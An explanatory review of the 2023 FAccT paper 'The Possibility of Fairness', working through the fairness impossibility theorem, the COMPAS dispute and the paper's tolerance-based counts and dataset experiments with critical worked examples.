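# "The Possibility of Fairness": Bell, Stoyanovich and co-authors on the impossibility theorem in practice

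## The impossibility theorem and the paper that revisits it

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the "impossibility theorem", a well-known negative result about fair prediction, is seldom an obstacle in practice. Under the theorem, a model that sorts people into yes and no cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision in two groups, except in two special cases. Bell and his co-authors accept the mathematics, but argue that practitioners are usually content with rates that differ by a few percentage points, and that once such small gaps count as equal, models that meet all the criteria together are "abundant, rather than rare".

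"The Possibility of Fairness" was presented in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Andrew Bell, a doctoral candidate at New York University (NYU), is the first author, and Julia Stoyanovich, who directs NYU's Center for Responsible AI, is the senior author. The other four are Lucius Bynum and Lucas Rosenblatt of NYU, and Nazarii Drushchak and Tetiana Zakharchenko of the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv. Zakharchenko is listed on the preprint as Tetiana Herasymova. The claim is also slightly milder in the preprint, which has "a large set of models" where the published abstract has "abundant sets".

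The collaboration came out of a remote research programme for Ukrainian students that Stoyanovich and Yaroslav Prytula, the dean of applied sciences in Lviv, set up after Russia's invasion in February 2022. The programme began on 20 June 2022, according to NYU's engineering school (NYU Tandon, 2022). Matthews (2023), in the engineering-education magazine *Prism*, reports that eighteen students joined eight teams for a planned six weeks. Herasymova, who held a PhD in linear algebra and was moving into data analytics, and Drushchak, a master's student, worked on the fairness question with Bell as their mentor. The organisers then extended the programme into 2023, and the team kept working on the question.

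### Five measures from one table

A model might flag some people in a group of 1,000 as likely to have a certain outcome, such as reoffending, failing a school year or defaulting on a loan. Later we learn which people had that outcome.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Does not have it | 77 | 623 | 700 |
| Total | 257 | 743 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome that the model wrongly flags, 77 of 700, or 11.0%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome that the model misses, 120 of 300, or 40%. Recall is one minus the FNR, or 60%. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 180 of 257, or 70%.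 Accuracy is the share of all people the model classifies correctly, 180 plus 623 out of 1,000, or 80.3%.

These measures have different denominators. The FPR is the share of people who are actually negative that the model wrongly flags, and the FNR is the share of people who are actually positive that it misses. The PPV is the share of flagged people who are actually positive. A defendant who would never reoffend has reason to care about the FPR, while a judge who reads "high risk" on a form wants to know the PPV. A model has parity in a measure when its value is the same in both groups.

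### The COMPAS dispute

The theorem grew out of a dispute over which of these measures to use. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, and courts in several American states have used it. In May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants high-risk but only about 23% of white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low-risk nearly twice as often as Black ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and appealed to predictive parity, that is, equal PPV. ProPublica's own numbers gave this defense some support. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported 59% for white and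 63% for Black defendants, "roughly the same rate". (An early version of their text presents these as rates of mistakes, but they are PPVs, as the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows by giving a PPV of 59.1% for white defendants from the same data.) As Raghavan (2024) points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, the two sides mostly agreed on the facts and disagreed about the right way to measure bias.

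### The identity behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. Her argument is one line of algebra, in which p stands for prevalence:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from the table in three steps. Multiplying the 300 people who have the outcome by recall, 1−FNR, gives 300 × 0.6 = 180 correct flags. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1−PPV)/PPV, here 77/180 or about 0.43, so the 180 correct flags come with 77 wrong ones. Dividing those 77 by the 700 people without the outcome gives a false positive rate of 11.0%. Writing p for 300/1,000 and 1−p for 700/1,000 turns this calculation into the formula. It holds for any table of this kind with at least one correct flag, regardless of how the model works or who built it.

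Now take two groups, and suppose that PPV and FNR are the same in both. The last two factors are then the same too, and the only thing left to differ is p/(1−p), the odds of having the outcome. The two FPRs must therefore stand in exactly the ratio of the prevalence odds. If prevalence is 30% in group A and 40% in group B, with a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 40% in both, then:

- Group A: FPR = 0.30/0.70 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.60 = 11.0%
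- Group B: FPR = 0.40/0.60 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.60 = 17.1%

The odds of having the outcome are 0.43 in group A and 0.67 in group B, and the false positive rates, 11.0% and 17.1%, are in the same ratio. Someone who will never have the outcome is therefore about one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group B as in group A. This happens because group B has more people with the outcome, so the model makes more correct flags there. At a fixed precision, more correct flags bring more wrong ones, and those fall on a smaller pool of people without the outcome.

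Something has to give, but we can choose what. Chouldechova lists three options, each of which keeps two parities and gives up the third. Holding group A as it is, they look like this for group B:

| Parity given up | FPR in B | FNR in B | PPV in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 17.1% | 40% | 70% |
| FNR | 11.0% | 61.4% | 70% |
| PPV | 11.0% | 40% | 78.4% |

In the second row, the model has to miss 61% of the people it is looking for to bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's without changing precision. Chouldechova found the same problem in the COMPAS data, where the FNR for Black defendants would have had to rise to around 70%. She thought that letting PPV differ may be better, at least in some cases, and remarked in passing that allowing even a small difference in PPV leaves a large range of feasible error rates.

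Her data put the recidivism rate at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, this difference alone would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. ProPublica found a wider gap, nearly double, mostly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The recidivism rates are probably too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled the dataset raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts PPV but hardly changes FPR and FNR. The identity still holds with the corrected figures.

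Unequal FPRs have consequences when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which high-risk defendants get the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the difference in FPR times the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the FPRs of 17.1% and 11.0% and a gap of one year, people in group B who would not reoffend serve about three weeks more on average.

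The theorem is usually stated with only two exceptions, equal prevalence and perfect prediction, but the identity allows a third. If PPV is 100% in both groups, the right-hand side is zero whatever the prevalence, so FPR is 0% in both groups. A model that flags only cases certain to be positive can therefore satisfy all three parities while missing 40% of the positive cases in each group (an FNR of 40%). Bell and colleagues exclude such "pathological cases" from their main calculations by capping PPV and FNR at 99%.

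The other wrinkle concerns accuracy. Bell and colleagues also state the theorem with accuracy in place of PPV, using a second identity:

Accuracy = (1−FNR) × p + (1−FPR) × (1−p)

For the table, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.89 × 0.7, or 80.3% again. "The Possibility of Fairness" treats the conflict between equal FPR, FNR and accuracy as a variation on the same impossibility, but it is a weaker one. When FPR equals FNR, accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence. A model with both rates at 20% is 80% accurate in every group, whether 5% or 50% of its members have the outcome. A fairly ordinary model can therefore have equal FPR, FNR and accuracy across groups with different prevalence. There is no similarly easy way to equalize all three measures when PPV replaces accuracy, and the conflict over COMPAS was about PPV.

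### The version for risk scores

Many tools, COMPAS among them, give a score and leave the decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the theorem for scores that stand for probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score and for both groups.
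- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that if a way of assigning scores meets all three, then either the data allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal prevalence. Both exceptions are easy to construct. If one can tell for certain who will have the outcome, one gives those people a score of 1 and everyone else 0. If prevalence is equal, one can give every single person the prevalence as their score, which meets all three conditions and is of no use to anybody. (More informative scores may also exist in that case, and the authors go on to ask how to find the most accurate.)

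The core of the proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it; the balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives (1−p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1−p) × (1−y)

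In the example, group A needs x = 0.43 × (1−y) and group B needs x = 0.67 × (1−y), where the multipliers are again the prevalence odds. If people with the outcome have an average score of y = 0.6, the average score x for people without it must be 0.17 in group A and 0.27 in group B, which breaks balance. The two lines meet only at perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0.

The two theorems share a basic structure but differ in what they compare and require. Chouldechova compares the error rates of yes-or-no flags at a chosen cutoff, while Kleinberg and colleagues compare average scores. The bigger difference is in the third condition. PPV parity requires only that a flag carry the same risk in both groups. Calibration requires this of every score and so, in the two-score case, of the absence of a flag as well. The cautious model is therefore no longer an exception. With no false positives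 and an FNR of 40%, 14.6% of the unflagged people in group A have the outcome, against 21.1% in group B, so calibration fails. Calibration doesn't guarantee PPV parity either, as Chouldechova notes. A calibrated score can still produce different PPVs at a given cutoff, because the people above the cutoff may be spread differently over the high scores.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a small error, then prediction must be nearly perfect or prevalence nearly equal across groups, with the approximation becoming exact as the error shrinks to zero. Bell and colleagues study the separate question of how much room this leaves at the tolerances people actually use.

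### From three criteria to one

Readers drew a practical lesson from the theorem almost immediately. A blog post of January 2017 was titled *Two out of three “fairness” criteria can be satisfied*, which is about as generous a reading as the theorem permits. Raghavan, who helped prove the result, is more pessimistic in retrospect. Companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google offer toolkits that test models for unfair behaviour, but he sees that a few simple measures cannot serve as a minimum standard, because every model will fail at least one of them. The same limit applies to human decision-makers, since the algebra covers any way of predicting risk, including a judge's intuition.

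According to Bell and colleagues, people who build models came to treat the theorem as a rule to choose one fairness metric. Designers of audits and bias-reduction methods often settle on a single measure and study how much enforcing it reduces accuracy. The evidence is a list of published methods, most of which enforce one measure and a few of which enforce two, rather than a survey of practitioners. Bell and colleagues say the theorem is only part of the reason for the habit. Still, the habit is more restrictive than the mathematics requires, because the theorem allows two parities to hold together and only rules out adding a third.

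A single fairness metric can also be insufficient. Bell and colleagues imagine a high school that predicts which students will fail ninth grade so that it can offer them tutoring. Its administrators may want to select as many underprivileged students as privileged ones, and also to overlook the same share of struggling students in each group (FNR parity). An audit that checks only one of these goals could miss a failure in the other.

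"The Possibility of Fairness" takes its title from its objection to the theorem's requirement of exact equality. Under that requirement, FPRs of 11.0% and 11.1% violate parity, and so do FPRs of 11.0% and 17.1%. Bell and colleagues doubt that many people who run a tutoring programme would treat the two gaps as equivalent.

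## How much a small tolerance allows

Bell and colleagues believe that practitioners accept small gaps, and write that a difference in FPR of "2%, 5% or even 10%" may be satisfactory, depending on the context. These are percentage points, so FPRs of 11% and 16% would be within a tolerance of 5. They cite no survey, guideline or legal rule for the three figures. They say in an appendix that fixing a tolerance in advance is very common among practitioners, again without a source. They advise choosing the number before building the model, in consultation with stakeholders and experts in the field.

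The premise is plausible, but the paper only asserts it, and the size of the tolerance matters a great deal. A 5-point tolerance allows a model to wrongly flag 50 more people in one group than in the other for every 1,000 people in each group who will not have the outcome. COMPAS would have exceeded even the loosest of the three tolerances, since its FPRs for Black and white defendants were about 22 points apart.

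### What the tolerance buys in one example

In the example of groups A and B, with prevalences of 30% and 40%, Chouldechova's identity left a gap of 6.1 points between the FPRs. Now let PPV in group B rise from 70% to 75%, with the FNR still at 40%:

FPR in B = 0.40/0.60 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.60 = 13.3%

Allowing a 5-point gap in PPV removes most of the FPR gap, which shrinks to 2.3 points. The FNR gap is still zero, so the model passes all three tests at a tolerance of 5 points.

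The same identity tells us how far apart the prevalences can be before this stops working. Keep group A as it is, and use up the whole tolerance on all three measures in group B, each in the direction that helps. The highest prevalence that group B can then have is as follows (the calculation is not in the paper):

| Tolerance | FNR in B | PPV in B | FPR in B | Highest prevalence in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
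| 0 points | 40% | 70% | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 points | 42% | 72% | 13.0% | 36.6% |
| 5 points | 45% | 75% | 16.0% | 46.6% |
| 10 points | 50% | 80% | 21.0% | 62.7% |

For this model, a 2-point tolerance is too small to accommodate a ten-point difference in prevalence, and a 5-point tolerance is more than enough. But the model now misses a larger share of the people who have the outcome in group B than in group A, and wrongly flags a larger share of those who don't. Each gap is small, and a test that checks each one separately will not detect that they all disadvantage the same group.

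### A formula for the accuracy version

To measure how common such models are, Bell and colleagues define the "fairness region", the set of all error-rate combinations that meet every parity constraint within the tolerance. They can calculate the region's exact size when the three measures are FPR, FNR and accuracy.

Write γ for the tolerance and ε for the difference in prevalence. Let p₂ be prevalence in the second group, and let each e be the second group's value minus the first's. Subtracting one group's accuracy identity from the other's and rearranging gives, for the first group's error rates:

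FPR − FNR = (e(accuracy) + p₂ × e(FNR) + (1−p₂) × e(FPR)) / ε

Each e lies between −γ and γ. Since p₂ and 1−p₂ add up to one, the bracket can be at most 2γ. The constraints therefore reduce to the single condition that FPR and FNR differ by at most 2γ/ε.

Picture a square with FPR along one side and FNR along the other, both running from 0 to 1. The condition picks out a band around the diagonal and leaves two triangular corners outside it. Together the corners have an area of (1 − 2γ/ε)², so the band has an area of

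1 − (1 − 2γ/ε)² = 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

With a tolerance of 5 points, the region fills 0.75 of the square when prevalences are 20 points apart and all of it when they are 10 points apart. The second result would mean that every pair of error rates is compatible with parity.

The value of 1 is slightly too high, because the formula ignores that the second group's rates have to stay between 0 and 100%. A model that flags everybody is 30% accurate in group A and 40% accurate in group B. If it misses 5% of the positive cases in B, accuracy there falls to 38%, which is still 8 points above A, so this corner of the square does not pass at a tolerance of 5. The derivation also needs 2γ to be at most ε, but the theorem as stated omits this condition. If tolerance and prevalence gap are both 10 points, the formula gives 4 − 4 = 0, although a looser tolerance can only enlarge the region.

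A more serious problem is that the region includes very bad classifiers. A classifier that is wrong about everyone has an FPR and an FNR of 100% and an accuracy of zero in both groups, so it satisfies all three parities exactly and sits in the middle of the band. Half of the band consists of classifiers whose FPR and FNR add up to more than 100%, which is worse than flagging people at random. The area measures how much the parity constraints exclude, not how many good models are left. A wide band around the line where FPR equals FNR is also not very surprising, because the three parities in the accuracy version never conflicted along that line.

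### Counting solutions for precision

PPV usually matters more than accuracy when places are limited. The algebra is complicated in this case, and Bell and colleagues found no formula for the size of the region. They first estimated its area by laying a grid of dots over a plot of FNR against PPV and counting the dots close to a solution. Because the grid adds its own error, they then used a constraint program, software that lists every solution to a set of equations.

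The program treats every rate as a whole number of percentage points. For a given pair of prevalences, it searches for values of FPR, FNR and PPV in each group that satisfy Chouldechova's identity exactly and differ between the groups by no more than the tolerance. Bell and colleagues ran it for eleven prevalences from 1% to 99%, which makes 121 pairs, and call each solution a "feasible model". Some of their counts:

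| Prevalences | Tolerance 0 | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0 | 12 | 250 | 3,666 |
| 30% and 40% | 0 | 25 | 487 | 4,911 |
| 40% and 50% | 0 | 106 | 1,116 | 8,264 |
| 30% and 50% | 0 | 12 | 257 | 2,269 |
| 30% and 30% | 305 | 737 | 1,627 | 4,309 |
| All 121 pairs | 3,640 | 9,964 | 36,796 | 199,314 |

At zero tolerance, solutions exist only where prevalences are equal, as the theorem demands. At 5 points the total is ten times as large, and Bell and colleagues describe the region as "quite dense" for prevalence differences below 20 points. They call this good news, since differences of 10 to 15 points are common and a tolerance of 5 is often reasonable. (Neither statement has a source.)

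Bell and colleagues used the stronger word "abundant" only in the published version, but the totals supporting it are the same as in the preprint.

The totals include eleven pairs in which both groups have the same prevalence, so there was no conflict to resolve. The paper does not add these pairs up separately, but they account for 23,002 of the 36,796 solutions at 5 points, or about 63%. Their share is 92% at 2 points and 31% at 10 points. Part of the tenfold growth therefore comes from pairs to which the theorem never applied. For prevalences of 30% and 40%, there are 487 solutions at 5 points, compared with 1,627 when both are 30% and 2,648 when both are 40%. A ten-point difference in prevalence thus removes at least two thirds of the solutions, and a twenty-point difference removes more. The 30% and 40% pair still has many solutions at 5 points, but it has only 25 at 2 points, where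 the word "abundant" is hard to defend.

The counts also depend on whole-number arithmetic. In the running example, the program leaves the model out because group A's FPR, 11.02%, is not a whole number. At zero tolerance, the counts for equal prevalences of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% are 306, 350, 305, 446 and 574. The count dips at 30% because of arithmetic, not fairness. The odds there are 3/7, and the seven makes whole-number solutions scarce. At 50%, the odds are 1 and drop out of the identity, so whole-number solutions are plentiful. Counting them directly, without the solver, also gives 574.

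This casts doubt on one of the paper's findings, that the region is densest when prevalences are close to 50%. Bell and colleagues point out that it is larger for 40% and 50% than for 10% and 20%, although the difference is ten points in both cases. A calculation without a grid points the other way. Hold PPV and FNR exactly equal in the two groups, and ask for what share of all PPV and FNR values the FPR gap stays within 5 points. The answer is 31% for prevalences of 40% and 50%, and 48% for 10% and 20%. False positives are rarer at low prevalence, so the gap between two such rates is smaller in points. (Measured as a ratio, the gap is larger at low prevalence, so the finding may yet hold under a different test.)

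When prevalence is 30% in one group and 40% in the other, 37% of the possible combinations of PPV and FNR allow both measures to be equal across the groups while FPR differs by no more than 5 percentage points. This result supports the paper's broader claim better than the solution counts do.

### Precision, scarce places and smaller groups

Many of the combinations that pass have a high PPV, because the factor (1−PPV)/PPV in the identity shrinks as PPV rises, which narrows the FPR gap. In the running example, if PPV is 90% instead of 70% in both groups, the FPRs are 2.9% and 4.4%, and the gap falls from 6.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

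Bell and colleagues see this effect in their counts too. At a tolerance of 5 points, their four bands of PPV, from lowest to highest, contain 7,554, 7,484, 7,879 and 10,007 solutions. They report this as an increase, though the second count is lower than the first and nearly all of the rise comes in the last band. The increase also doesn't hold for every pair of prevalences, since the counts for 30% and 40% are 105, 126, 89 and 90. Over 40% of the solutions in the top band come from pairs in which both prevalences are 80% or more, where a PPV of 75% or 80% is no better than picking people at random.

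The paper's argument about scarce resources builds on this result. Suppose a school can tutor only k students and takes those with the highest risk scores. Proposition 3.5 states that if the scores are well calibrated, reducing k raises PPV. This follows because the expected PPV is the average probability of the k people on the list, so removing those with the lowest probabilities raises the average, or leaves it unchanged if the scores are tied. Since a higher PPV goes with more solutions, Bell and colleagues conclude that a tighter limit can make fair models easier to find. The link between PPV and the number of solutions, however, rests on the uneven pattern in the four bands rather than on a proof. The proposition also concerns PPV over the whole list and does not show that reducing k brings the two groups' PPVs closer together.

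There is a simpler reason why scarcity helps, and it is less encouraging. Imagine two schools of 1,000 students, in which 300 and 400 are going to fail. Each has 50 tutoring places, and 35 of the 50 go to students who would have failed:

| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| FPR | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| FNR | 88.3% | 91.3% |

No gap exceeds 3 points, even without any adjustment. With 300 places in each school and the same PPV, the FNRs would be 30% and 47.5%, a gap far outside any of the tolerances, though giving the second school more places would narrow it. The small programme stays within the tolerances because it misses around nine in ten struggling students in each school, so the schools' FNRs can't differ much.

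Dividing people into smaller groups makes parity harder to achieve. By Proposition 3.4, when two groups are merged, the prevalence of the merged group lies between the two original ones. So splitting a group by a second attribute, such as sex, produces one part at or below the old prevalence and one at or above it. Suppose group A's prevalence is 30%, with men at 25% and women at 35%, and group B's is 40%, with men at 35% and women at 45%. Splitting both groups by sex increases the largest difference in prevalence from 10 to 20 points. Splitting can never shrink the largest difference, so Bell and colleagues expect fewer feasible models for intersectional groups, which are defined by several attributes at once. They add that this is no argument against considering such groups, since some chance of a fair model usually remains. The grid counts can't be used to estimate that chance because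 they cover only two groups at a time, whereas four groups form six pairs that must all stay within the tolerance.

### The approximate theorem of 2016

All this might seem to contradict the approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. In their summary of it, Bell and colleagues use the same symbol, ε, for the tolerance, the difference in prevalence and the distance from perfect prediction, which could suggest that a 5% tolerance covers only a five-point difference in prevalence. The actual bound is much looser. Writing t for the tolerance, it is

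f(t) = √t × max(1, 3√t + 3/4)

If a risk score meets the three conditions to within t, then either the prevalences differ by at most f(t), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(t) in both groups. The proof relaxes each step of the proof for the exact case. If the prevalences are more than √t apart, the balance conditions can hold only if most of the total score goes to people with the outcome.

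For t = 0.05 the bound is 0.32. Two groups with prevalences of 30% and 40% are well within it, so the theorem requires nothing of the predictor, and the same goes for a difference of 20 points. Only beyond 32 points does it demand good prediction, and then an average score of 0.68 is enough. To rule out a ten-point difference for an ordinary predictor, the tolerance would have to be below about 0.9%. The two papers are therefore compatible, but the older one does not prove the newer one right. It sets a limit on what approximate fairness allows, without showing that fair scores exist everywhere inside that limit. (A later result, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), describes the exchange between permitted unfairness and predictive signal as a straight line.)

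The two tolerances also use different units. The t in the older theorem is a proportion, while Bell and colleagues' tolerance is in percentage points. For an FPR of 11.0%, a tolerance of 5% is about half a point, but a tolerance of 5 points is nearly half the rate. In the adjusted example, the FPRs of 11.0% and 13.3% differ by 2.3 points, or 21% of the lower rate. As a rough comparison, applying that 21% to the older theorem gives a bound of 0.97, which excludes almost nothing.

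Bell and colleagues recognise that a tolerance in percentage points can allow large relative differences between groups when rates are low. In an appendix, they describe a model with an FPR of 0.2% in one group and 4% in the other. The model passes at a tolerance of 5 points, even though people without the outcome are twenty times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the second group. The researchers doubt that practitioners would want this, and they compare the groups by ratio in their experiments on real data.

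## What the experiments on five datasets show

A solution on a grid of percentages may not match any real population, so Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in real data. For each dataset, they asked whether it was possible to pick k people so that FPR, FNR and PPV all pass a parity test, without lowering PPV.

### The optimiser and its errors

A program called an optimiser picks the list of k people with the most true positives. It has access to everyone's true outcome, so without further constraints it would pick only people who have the outcome, as long as there were enough of them, and PPV would be 100%. To imitate a fallible model, Bell and colleagues require 30% of each list to be false positives, which caps PPV at 70%. They call the 30% figure arbitrary.

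The optimisation problem printed in their appendix has no line that imposes the 30%, but the results fit a hard requirement. In one task, 78.2% of the sample have the outcome and 21.8% don't. A list of 75% of the sample would need false positives amounting to 22.5% of the sample, which is more than there are, and the passing range for men and women duly stops at 70%. With the cap raised to 85%, the limit disappears. (The 30% is also only a minimum. If 5% of students have the outcome, a list of half the students has to consist mostly of errors.)

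The optimiser uses only true outcomes and group membership, not grades, absences, payment histories or symptoms. With two groups, the result therefore depends on four numbers, the counts of people with and without the outcome in each group. "Real data" here means real group sizes and prevalences.

The PPV constraint makes the problem slow to solve, so the researchers worked with samples that keep each group's size and prevalence in proportion. They repeated six of the tests on samples of up to about 52,000 people and got the same answers. The matching answers are some reassurance that the software works, but they were expected because only the proportions matter.

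### From points to ratios

The experiments also use a different parity test from the grid counts, which used gaps in percentage points. Bell and colleagues divide each group's rate by that of a reference group, usually the majority, and require the result to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. They use ratios because false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would pass a 5-point test even though one is 20 times the other.

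The change makes the test stricter for rates below about 25% and looser for rates above it, because a fifth of 25% is 5 points. If the reference group's FPR is 11%, the other group's may be 6% to 16% under a 5-point tolerance, but only 8.8% to 13.2% under the ratio test. If the reference group's PPV is 70%, the other group's may be 65% to 75% under the 5-point tolerance and 56% to 84% under the ratio test.

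The window from 0.8 to 1.2 is also asymmetric, because the inverse of 1.2 is 0.83, not 0.8, so whether a model passes can depend on which group is the reference. The adjusted model for groups A and B, for example, has FPRs of 11.0% and 13.3%. It fails with A as the reference group, where the ratio is 1.21, but passes with B as the reference, where the ratio is 0.83.

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, a theoretical paper on the limits of fair learning, prefers ratios for the same reason. But Than warns that a ratio can exaggerate trivial differences when both rates are close to zero, and proposes ignoring relative comparisons below a certain floor. Bell and colleagues set no such floor, but they excuse some ratios outside the window as rounding errors or as "pathological" cases, in which a group has only one or two false positives or false negatives.

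The switch matters for their advice to practitioners. In their discussion, they write that a 5% margin of error allowed feasible solutions when prevalences differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20. They are unsure how well this generalises, but they apply it to American high schools, where they put the graduation gap between minority and majority students at roughly 10 points. They expect that good models meeting several criteria are possible there. The support for the 5% figure comes from the grid, and they did not test it in the experiments.

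The difficulty of passing a ratio test with a 10-point gap in prevalence depends on which outcome the model predicts. Suppose 90% of one group graduate and 80% of the other. The ratio of prevalences is about 1.1 to 1 if the model predicts graduation, but 2 to 1 (20% to 10%) if it predicts dropping out. The results below suggest that the test is much harder to pass in the second case, even though the students and the gap are the same.

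### Thirty-two tests

The five datasets provide 16 prediction tasks. For most tasks, Bell and colleagues group people by more than one attribute, which gives 32 pairs of task and attribute.

| Dataset | Records | What is predicted | Groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian school-leaving exams, 2021 | 389,322 | Results in eight subjects | Sex; rural or urban | 16 |
| Folktables (US census survey), New York, 2018 | Millions nationwide | Employment, income, public medical coverage, mobility, travel time | Sex; race | 10 |
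| Two Portuguese high schools, 2005–06 | 1,044 | Risk of failing | Sex; rural or urban; parents' education | 3 |
| Customers of a Taiwanese bank, 2005 | 30,000 | Loan default | Sex; education | 2 |
| Patients of a hospital in Sylhet, Bangladesh | 520 | Early-stage diabetes | Sex | 1 |

Half of the pairs come from one set of exams, so the 32 results are less varied than "five datasets" might suggest.

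For each pair, the researchers report the range of k, as a share of the sample, over which the optimiser finds a passing list with no loss of PPV. The smallest k in their tables is 5%. Fifteen pairs pass at every k, fourteen over part of the range, and three at none. Sorted by the largest difference in prevalence between groups, the results are:

| Difference in prevalence | Pairs | Pass at every k | Pass at some k | Pass at no k |
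|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 points | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Over 10 points | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Nearly half of the pairs have prevalences less than 5 points apart, and these supply twelve of the fifteen complete successes. Among the eight pairs with a difference above 10 points, only income by sex passes throughout. (Bell and colleagues overlook it when they write that the difference is below 10% in all such pairs; it is 11.37 points.)

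"Every k" cannot be quite literally true, either. If k is 100%, the list contains everybody, and each group's PPV equals its prevalence. In five of the fifteen pairs, the prevalences are too far apart for the PPVs to pass. In geography, for example, they are 4.2% for girls and 6.3% for boys.

The percentage-point difference between two groups' prevalences is a poor guide to which pairs fail. For the German exam by territory, prevalence is 27.0% among rural students and 8.6% among urban students, a difference of 18.4 points, and no k passes. For travel time by race, the difference is larger, at 20.64 points, yet lists of 5% to 55% of the sample pass. Bell and colleagues attribute the contrast to the travel-time prevalences being closer to 50%, consistent with their conclusion from the grid.

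The ratio of highest to lowest prevalence explains the results more simply. It is 3.1 in the German exam and only 1.4 in travel time. The three pairs that fail have the highest ratios of all 32: the German exam by territory (3.1), the Ukrainian-language exam by sex (2.5) and loan default by education (2.4). Diabetes is fourth at 2.0 and passes only from 5% to 10%. No pair with a ratio above 1.5 passes at every k. This ranking is not in the paper, but it is roughly what one should expect from a test that compares rates by ratio.

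A second reason is that the same k can be a scarce allocation in one task and a generous one in another. If a list holds 5% of the sample and 70% of it is correct, it reaches 31% of the German students who have the outcome but only 6.5% of the people who have it in the travel-time task. The travel-time task still passes at k = 55%, where the list reaches about 72% of those with the outcome, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the result. This makes it one of the better pieces of evidence for the paper's claim.

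### Smaller groups and higher precision

For the five American tasks, the researchers also divided people by race and sex together, which gives eight groups. Since splitting groups can only widen the largest difference in prevalence, they expected fewer fair models. The results are mixed:

| Task | Passing k, by race | Passing k, by race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | All | All |
| Income | 5–50% | 5–35% |
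| Public medical coverage | 5–60% | All |
| Mobility | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Travel time | 5–55% | 5–80% |

The difference in prevalence rises in all five tasks, but the range shrinks in one and grows in two. This may be because the test compares each group only with the reference group. Two groups with rates 0.8 and 1.2 times the reference rate both pass, even though the second rate is 50% higher than the first. Splitting by sex also changes which group serves as the reference.

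Small numbers are a further problem. The income sample has 1,031 people, so a list of 5% has about 52 names, and 15 or 16 of them are false positives spread over eight groups. That is about two per group, the level at which Bell and colleagues start to excuse ratios outside the window, so a pass at the low end of this range means very little.

In another check, they raised the cap on PPV from 70% to 85%. They report that higher PPV "generally increases" the range of passing k, but 25 of the 32 ranges stay the same. Five grow, including German by territory, which now passes for k from 5% to 10%. Two of the five are the mobility tasks, where a PPV of 70% had been worse than picking people at random.

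Two ranges, physics and geography by sex, shrink from every k to a maximum of 90%. The cap can't be the cause, because only 8.3% of the physics students have the outcome, and PPV is therefore below 10% on any list of more than 90% of them, whatever the cap. The cause may be rounding or the way the researchers identified the ranges, by looking for where the constrained results "meaningfully deviate" from the unconstrained ones.

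### The diabetes list

The diabetes task has by far the largest difference in prevalence, 90.1% among women and 44.8% among men, and it still passes at k = 5% and 10%. The sample is small enough to work out what a passing list looks like. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

The published percentages imply 192 women, of whom 173 are ill, and 328 men, of whom 147 are ill. At k = 5% the list has 26 people, 18 of them ill and 8 healthy. There are only 19 healthy women, against 181 healthy men, so to keep the FPRs close the list can include about one healthy woman and seven healthy men. The PPV test then limits how many ill women can accompany the one healthy woman. With five, women's PPV would be too high relative to men's. The most the test allows is four:

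| | Women | Men | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people picked | 4 of 173 | 14 of 147 | |
| Healthy people picked | 1 of 19 | 7 of 181 | |
| PPV | 80.0% | 66.7% | 1.20 |
| FPR | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.36 |
| FNR | 97.7% | 90.5% | 1.08 |
| Recall | 2.3% | 9.5% | 0.24 |

The FPR ratio is outside the window. No list with eight healthy people does better, because the number of women must be whole, so the reported pass must rely on the exception for rounding and tiny counts. This is a minor problem compared with the one in the last two rows, where the list passes the FNR test even though an ill man is four times as likely to be picked as an ill woman.

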